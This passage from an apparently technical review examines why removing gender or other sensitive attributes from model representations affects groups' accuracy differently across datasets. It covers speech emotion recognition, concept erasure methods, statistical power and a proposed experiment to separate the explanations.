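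Small groups can also cause problems for invariance training. Class-conditional invariance widened the equalized-odds gap on the Communities and Crime data. Parikh and colleagues note that one of the subsets it had to match contained fewer than 80 rows.

Later theory has relaxed some of the assumptions. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied regression with an adjustable penalty on large weights. They proved that a penalty slightly weaker than the one that minimises test error reduces the model's reliance on the spurious feature, with some loss of accuracy. Tuning for average accuracy therefore does not minimise this reliance.

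Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, trained networks of different sizes to detect blond hair in CelebA, with a penalty for missing blond men and blond women at different rates. The penalty worked in small networks but had almost no effect in networks large enough to fit every training photograph, as Zietlow and colleagues' argument about large networks would suggest. Stopping training early made it effective again. Veldanda and colleagues point out that a penalty on demographic parity would not lose its effect in this way. Gradient reversal should not either, because it does not depend on the model's errors.

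A classifier may have few labelled training examples even when it uses representations from a large model pretrained on far more data. The evidence on removing sensitive attributes from such representations is mixed. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) reports removing sex and age from a pretrained CT model's representations without reducing its accuracy in predicting lung cancer risk. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), applying LEACE to chest X-ray models reduced age-related disparity, but the removal was incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still identify sex almost perfectly from one model (AUROC 0.994).

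The effect also depends on what researchers remove. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compared two features, punctuation and the overlap in words between two sentences. Removing information about word overlap from a language model's representation sharply lowered accuracy on the minority group of examples, while removing information about punctuation had little effect. The paper's explanation is that word overlap is useful in combination with other features, so removing it also destroys those combinations.

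Such a loss would remain even with unlimited data. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculate its minimum size for models that tutoring software uses to predict students' performance. If the two groups' average predictions must be equal, the squared error of the best possible model rises by at least

p₀p₁Δ² / R²

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the data, Δ is the gap in the best model's average predictions, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the model's inputs explain. With equal groups, a gap of 0.2 and an R² of 0.5, the minimum is 0.02. In their student data, the groups differed mainly in how much they knew, so removing the group difference removed information about knowledge itself.

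*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) proposes a control for medical image models that can help show whether a loss in performance comes from removing a particular attribute or from removal in general. The researcher shuffles the sex and age labels among patients 100 times, removes the resulting meaningless directions from the representation each time, and compares those losses with the loss from removing the real sex and age directions. Running this control separately for men and women could show whether removing the real directions affects the two groups more unequally than removing arbitrary ones would.

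## Why the pattern changes between datasets

In the 2020 experiment, hiding gender from the activation models lowered women's scores by five points on one dataset, while on another it lowered both genders' scores by one point. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. The datasets differ in their speakers, languages and settings. Many have so few speakers that the differences could be due to chance. Training may hide gender well on one dataset and poorly on another. Gender and emotion may also share more cues in some recordings than in others, and hiding gender would damage more of the information about emotion in those recordings.

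### Different people and recordings

In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) tested the same emotion models in two languages. The models learned emotion from the English labels of MSP-Podcast, and the researchers adapted them to the Taiwanese Mandarin speech of BIIC-Podcast. Each model answered one yes-or-no question, such as whether a recording was angry, so guessing gives an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 50%. The researchers then reweighted the English data to make the models treat men and women more equally. The table shows the parity gap, here the difference between how often the model answered "yes" for men and for women.

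| Emotion | English, before → after reweighting | Mandarin, before → after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.352 → 0.121 | 0.541 → 0.320 |
| Happiness | 0.375 → 0.135 | 0.540 → 0.411 |
| Anger | 0.380 → 0.159 | 0.534 → 0.321 |
| Sadness | 0.356 → 0.277 | 0.567 → 0.404 |

After reweighting, the gap for anger was twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that fairness on one dataset does not carry over to another. But the Mandarin gaps were larger to begin with, and reweighting narrowed them by almost as much as the English gaps, 0.18 on average compared with 0.19. Reweighting reduced the equalized-odds gap less in Mandarin (by 0.09) than in English (by 0.14).

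The effect on accuracy differed more between the languages. For anger in English, UAR fell from 65.4 to 59.9 for men and from 68.3 to 63.4 for women, so the losses were similar. In Mandarin, it fell from 58.0 to 49.9 for men and from 71.8 to 58.4 for women, so women lost about five points more than men. For all four emotions, the gender that lost more accuracy in English lost less in Mandarin. The same models produced both sets of scores, so differences in training cannot explain this reversal. However, a second table in the paper, discussed below, makes the reversal less certain.

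The researchers also tried gradient reversal on both languages at once. A fuller version added a similarity loss, which pulls speakers of the same gender together across languages and pushes men and women apart. The table gives results on the Mandarin test set, with UAR in percent.

| Emotion | Reweighting: men, women | Parity gap | Gradient reversal: men, women | Parity gap | With similarity loss: men, women | Parity gap |
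|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 59.0, 68.4 | 0.391 | 62.9, 66.1 | 0.281 | 68.2, 65.8 | 0.205 |
| Happiness | 59.3, 64.6 | 0.412 | 63.9, 66.4 | 0.273 | 61.6, 64.8 | 0.223 |
| Anger | 53.0, 45.4 | 0.363 | 70.2, 68.8 | 0.322 | 68.2, 70.1 | 0.260 |
| Sadness | 61.8, 53.0 | 0.398 | 61.2, 64.2 | 0.251 | 65.4, 62.4 | 0.236 |

With either version of gradient reversal, the men's and women's scores were within about three points of each other. Compared with the adapted model before any fairness treatment, gradient reversal raised the worse-served gender's score by 8 to 12 points for every emotion and lowered the better-served gender's by at most 3, so it narrowed the gap mostly by levelling up. The parity gaps were still above 0.2, which means the models still predicted "yes" much more often for one gender. The resulting errors partly cancel out in UAR.

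The improvement would be expected if a change of population caused the original problem, because training now included both populations. But the researchers did not test gradient reversal on English alone, so the benefit may have come from the method rather than the Mandarin recordings.

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models, some with adversarial removal of age, race or sex, and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate on the original data were also more accurate at other hospitals, but models that were fairer on the original data were not consistently fairer there. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, they tended to be less fair.

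Yang and colleagues also measured how each group's error rate changed between datasets. One model, trained on X-rays from California, wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate there. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest on new data, which is one result in favour of removing it.

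Populations can differ in more than base rates. Pang and colleagues used matching lines of dialogue in English and Japanese. Both test sets contain 501 utterances by women and 459 by men, and the emotion labels carry over from the original, so each emotion should be equally common in both languages for each gender. Yet with speech alone, Voxtral's gender gap in F1 was 7.6 points in English and 0.2 in Japanese, while Qwen2-Audio's was 0.9 in English and 3.6 in Japanese. The languages, the voices and what each model had learned about them must account for these differences.

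 *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) gives conditions under which a fixed model's gaps stay the same in a new population. If X is the model's input,

- the parity gap stays the same if P(X | gender) is the same in both populations
- the equalized-odds gap stays the same if P(X | label, gender) is the same in both populations

A researcher could resample the Mandarin recordings until each emotion is as common among men, and among women, as it is in the English recordings. If the parity gap then fell to the English level, different base rates would explain the difference between the datasets. If error rates among people with the same label still differed, the cause would be how people express the emotion, how the equipment recorded them or how raters labelled them. Asking the same bilingual raters to label both datasets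 would help separate the effect of labelling from the other two.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives upper limits on how unfair a model can become when a population changes by a limited amount, including when only the base rates change. A gap above the limit for base rates would show that something else had changed too.

### Chance

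Upadhyay and colleagues' paper reports the reweighted model twice, in separate tables. The Mandarin scores should be nearly the same in both.

| Emotion | First table: men, women | Second table: men, women |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67.3, 59.1 | 59.0, 68.4 |
| Happiness | 58.9, 69.4 | 59.3, 64.6 |
| Anger | 49.9, 58.4 | 53.0, 45.4 |
| Sadness | 54.6, 65.0 | 61.8, 53.0 |

The favoured gender reverses for every emotion except happiness. The paper states that the later experiment used the same settings as the earlier one, and it doesn't explain the difference. The scores in the first table are averages of ten runs, which should remove most of the variation from random starting points. Chance in training is therefore unlikely to explain swings of 16 to 19 points in the gap between men and women. In English, the gap differed by less than three points between the tables.

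A copying error is also possible, since swapping the men's and women's scores for the three reversed emotions would bring every score within six points of its value in the first table. Whatever the cause, the reversal affects the comparison between languages. With the scores from the second table, the gender that fared worse after reweighting differs between English and Mandarin for only two of the four emotions.

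Even error-free results can be uncertain when they come from few speakers. Suppose a test set has five men and five women, as IEMOCAP does, and hiding gender changes individual speakers' scores by amounts with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the difference in change is then

√(3²/5 + 3²/5) ≈ 1.9 points

If women appeared to lose 2 points more than men, the 95% confidence interval would run from 6.4 points more than men to 2.4 points less. This interval assumes a spread of 3 points across speakers, because the results of the emotion experiments do not include each speaker's change. If that assumption is about right, chance could explain the differences in most of the 16 comparisons in the 2020 experiment, where only two exceeded 0.02.

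A study would need about 35 speakers of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and about 140 of each for a difference of 1 point.

Training the models more times cannot make up for a lack of speakers. Let s be the spread between speakers, t the spread that retraining adds to the difference in change, n the number of speakers of each gender and R the number of training runs. Then

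standard error = √(2s²/n + t²/R)

With s = 3, t = 2 and five speakers of each gender, increasing the number of runs from 3 to 20 lowers the standard error only from 2.2 to 1.9 points. With 50 speakers of each gender and 20 runs, the standard error is 0.7 points.

A permutation test can show whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would produce. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) uses one to compare groups of synthetic voices, shuffling whole voices between groups instead of single recordings. To test the difference in change between genders, a researcher would calculate each speaker's change, then repeatedly shuffle the gender labels among the speakers, recalculating the difference each time. If many of the shuffled differences were as large as the real one, chance would be enough to explain it.

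### Incomplete removal

Two models may both count as invariant even though one reveals much more about gender than the other. Elazar and Goldberg found early evidence of this in models that read tweets. One model predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, and others predicted whether it mentioned another user. The researchers used gradient reversal to hide the author's race, gender or age, with dialect as a stand-in for race, and then trained a probe on each finished representation. Guessing would score 50% in every column of the table.

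| Task and hidden attribute | Task accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 → 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 → 57.3 |

In all four cases, the opposing classifier used in training ended near 50% accuracy, so the models looked equally invariant. But for race in the sentiment model, gradient reversal had removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, while for gender it had removed less than a fifth. The loss in task accuracy did not correspond to the amount removed. Hiding gender lowered task accuracy by 1.9 points although it removed very little, while hiding race from the mention model did not lower it at all.

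In the sentiment model, the probe for race scored 56.0% and the opposing classifier scored 49.0%, although both had the same design and used the same data. On tweets not used in training, a probe reached 59.7%.

Stronger training helped only sometimes, and no setting worked best for every attribute. Using five opposing classifiers lowered the figure from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn its task.

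Some of the remaining information came from unusual language. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times and found that at least nine of the ten probes correctly identified the dialect of 776 of the 10,000 tweets. Words that appeared only in these consistently classified tweets tended to be rarer in the training data, so the model may have seen them too rarely to learn to hide the dialect they indicate. In speech, training might similarly hide the gender of typical speakers better than that of speakers with unusual voices.

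A probe that scores below chance can also be misleading. Upadhyay and colleagues present gender-detection accuracies of 36% in English and 35% in Mandarin for anger as evidence that their method neutralises gender. But if men and women are equally common, reversing the answers of a classifier that is right 36% of the time makes it right 64% of the time.

Newer methods modify finished representations and aim to defeat nonlinear probes. Three of them work as follows.

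- LEOPARD, by Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keeps only a chosen number of dimensions, selected so that the groups' distributions match as closely as possible.
- Obliviator, by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reduces a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC, which is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. It works in stages, and after each one it makes the information needed for the task easier to find.
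- The method of Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trains an encoder to produce a new representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from it. The decoder also receives the attribute, so the encoder has no need to keep it.

If x is the original representation, c the attribute, e the encoder and d the decoder, Simai and colleagues minimise

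average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c)

The first term preserves information and the second removes the attribute.

All three teams tested their methods on Bias in Bios, a set of short online biographies. The task is to predict a person's occupation, and the sensitive attribute is gender. The table shows percentage accuracy using BERT representations. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods. Always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate.

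| Method | Gender probe | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, using occupation labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56 | about 74 |

Five of these methods and settings have almost the same probe score, but their occupation accuracy ranges from 51% to 74%. Much of the accuracy lost with the weaker methods therefore came from discarding information that they could have kept. Two emotion studies may get different results just because they use different removal methods.

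The results also depend on the strength of the probe. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests, gender could be predicted only 3 points better than by guessing after KRaM was applied. Akbari and colleagues took the best result from several nonlinear probes, which beat guessing by at least 8 points for every earlier method they tested on the same kind of representation, including KRaM. The teams ran KRaM separately, so their settings may also have differed.

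These papers do not report how much accuracy men and women each lost.

Two emotion datasets may show different patterns because gender was removed more thoroughly on one than on the other. Researchers could test this by varying the strength of removal on each dataset and plotting every group's change in score against the best probe's score for predicting gender. If the datasets showed the same pattern at equal probe scores, uneven removal probably caused the original difference.

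### Overlap between gender and emotion

Even complete removal can have different costs, depending on how much of the useful information also reveals the attribute. Simai and colleagues varied this overlap in a simulation. Each artificial example contained three independent numbers, u₀, u₁ and u₂, which the representation was supposed to preserve. The sensitive attribute had four values, depending on which quarter of the range of scores s fell into, where

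s = αu₀ + √(1 − α²) · noise

The number u₀ was unrelated to the attribute at α = 0 and determined it completely at α = 1. After erasure, a probe for the attribute stayed at chance for every value of α. The numbers u₁ and u₂ remained almost perfectly recoverable, but u₀ became harder to recover as α increased, so erasure damaged only the information that overlapped with the attribute.

Men and women may express emotion differently from one dataset to another, which could explain why the gender that loses more accuracy also changes. Suppose that in one dataset women show excitement mainly by raising their pitch and men mainly by speaking louder. Pitch also reveals gender, so hiding gender would make excitement harder to recognise in women. If men in another dataset relied more on pitch and women on loudness, hiding gender would reduce accuracy more for men.

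Results on text fit the idea that removing a sensitive attribute lowers accuracy more when the attribute overlaps with the task label. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests, FaRM lowered occupation accuracy by 24 points when it hid gender, but sentiment accuracy by only 2 points when it hid race. Many occupations have unequal numbers of men and women, whereas the sentiment data were balanced by race. Akbari and colleagues varied the balance, so that as many as 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. Obliviator reduced sentiment accuracy more as the imbalance grew.

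Overlap also depends on the model that produced the representation. When Obliviator could use the occupation labels, it hid gender almost completely in representations from DeepSeek, a larger language model than BERT, with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and is not necessarily a fact about the world.

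In speech, the type of input also affects the gender gap. When Pang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a transcript along with the recording, recognition improved in all three languages, but the average gender gap fell only in English, from 6.0 to 4.2 points. It rose from 3.7 to 6.0 in German and from 2.6 to 4.3 in Japanese. These are baseline gaps, so they show that the cues available to a model affect men and women differently, but not the effect of removing gender information.

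The evidence on acted speech is weaker. Actors may exaggerate their pitch, which would increase the overlap with gender. The largest loss for women in the 2020 experiment was on MSP-Improv, which is acted. But IEMOCAP is also acted, and it showed almost no difference between the genders when the models used sound.

### An audit with synthetic voices

Recordings of real people make overlap hard to isolate, because men and women in a dataset usually say different things and express different emotions. Shamsaie and Modarressi avoided this problem by generating the speech. Their audit, TRIAD, combines 120 sentences, 24 synthetic voices and 10 styles, such as cheerful, angry and whispered. The voices cover two genders, three age groups and four accents. Every voice speaks every sentence in every style, so neither the words nor the styles are related to gender in the resulting 28,800 recordings.

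Two commercial speech models still recognised the styles more accurately in female voices (71.4% vs 65.2% for gpt-realtime-2, and 73.0% vs 67.9% for gemini-3.1-flash-live). Unequal base rates cannot explain these gaps. However, all the recordings came from one synthesiser, which may have expressed the styles more clearly in female voices.

For ten open models, the researchers measured how much the parts of a representation that identify the words overlap with the parts that identify the voice. They took the eight most informative directions for each and calculated

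Λ = (1/8) · Σ cos² θᵢ

where the θᵢ are the angles between the two sets of directions. Λ is 0 if the sets are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. It ranged from 0.29 for WavLM to 0.56 for Parakeet, a speech-recognition model. Shamsaie and Modarressi prove, for a simplified model of representations, that a larger Λ makes the average output of a linear probe differ more between groups. In the ten models, Λ had a correlation of 0.93 with this difference.

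The result is less informative about emotion than about words, because Λ does not measure the overlap between voice and expression. In the published figures, models with more overlap between words and voice tended to have smaller gender differences in how well they represented style, with a correlation of about −0.4. Emotion2vec had one of the lowest values of Λ but the largest gender difference. Ten models are too few to establish a trend, but the figures do not support using Λ to predict gender gaps in emotion recognition.

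Shamsaie and Modarressi propose separating the information instead of deleting it. They add a small network called ORCA to an existing speech model and train it to represent words, voice and style along different directions. A penalty keeps the three sets of directions perpendicular, and every training batch represents the 24 voices equally. An emotion classifier can then use the style directions without picking up much about the voice.

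With WavLM, ORCA lowered Λ from 0.29 to 0.08. On real recordings from CREMA-D, the gender gap in UAR fell from 4.4 to 1.8 points, and on MSP-Podcast the gap in valence scores fell from 0.07 to 0.03. The paper states that "No group is made worse to equalize." Its speech recognition results support this, with the error rate falling from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served accent group and from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served. For emotion, the paper reports only the gaps.

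Separation may not be the only reason for the smaller gaps, because ORCA also trained on balanced samples of labelled real speech, which the unmodified WavLM had not seen. The full method reduced the accent gap in how well WavLM represented words from 0.041 to 0.019. The gap was 0.034 without the penalty and 0.029 without balanced batches, so both parts contributed.

ORCA does not protect privacy. It made the synthetic voices slightly easier to identify from WavLM's representation, because it is designed to preserve information about the voice. It is useful when the aim is equal accuracy and nobody needs to hide the speaker's gender.

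### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test all four explanations by independently varying the population, the random starting point, the strength of removal and the amount of overlap. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different population | The dataset used for testing, with the trained models held fixed | The difference in change depends on the test set more than on the training set |
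| Chance | The speakers and the random starting points | Shuffled gender labels, or pairs of baseline models with different starting points, give differences just as large |
| Incomplete removal | The strength of removal | The datasets agree once the best probe scores equally on each |
| Overlap | How strongly emotional cues also reveal gender | The group whose cues overlap more with gender loses more, even at equal probe scores and base rates |

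The researchers would need at least three emotion datasets with the same labels, one of them acted. Each dataset would need at least 35 test speakers of each gender. On every dataset, they would train a baseline model and models with four strengths of removal, using the same network and 20 random starting points. They would test every model on every dataset and record a score for each speaker.

Repeating part of the experiment with less training data would show how much the results depend on the model's predictions for cases that data does not cover.

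Overlap has to be varied on its own, because real datasets differ in too many other ways. Researchers could have actors of both genders perform every sentence in every emotion, then use software to move the men's and women's average pitch closer together or further apart while keeping the words, emotions and base rates the same. If overlap in pitch causes the unequal losses, those losses should shrink as the averages move closer.

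The main experiment would require 300 trained models, less than a tenth of the number that Yang and colleagues trained for their X-ray study.
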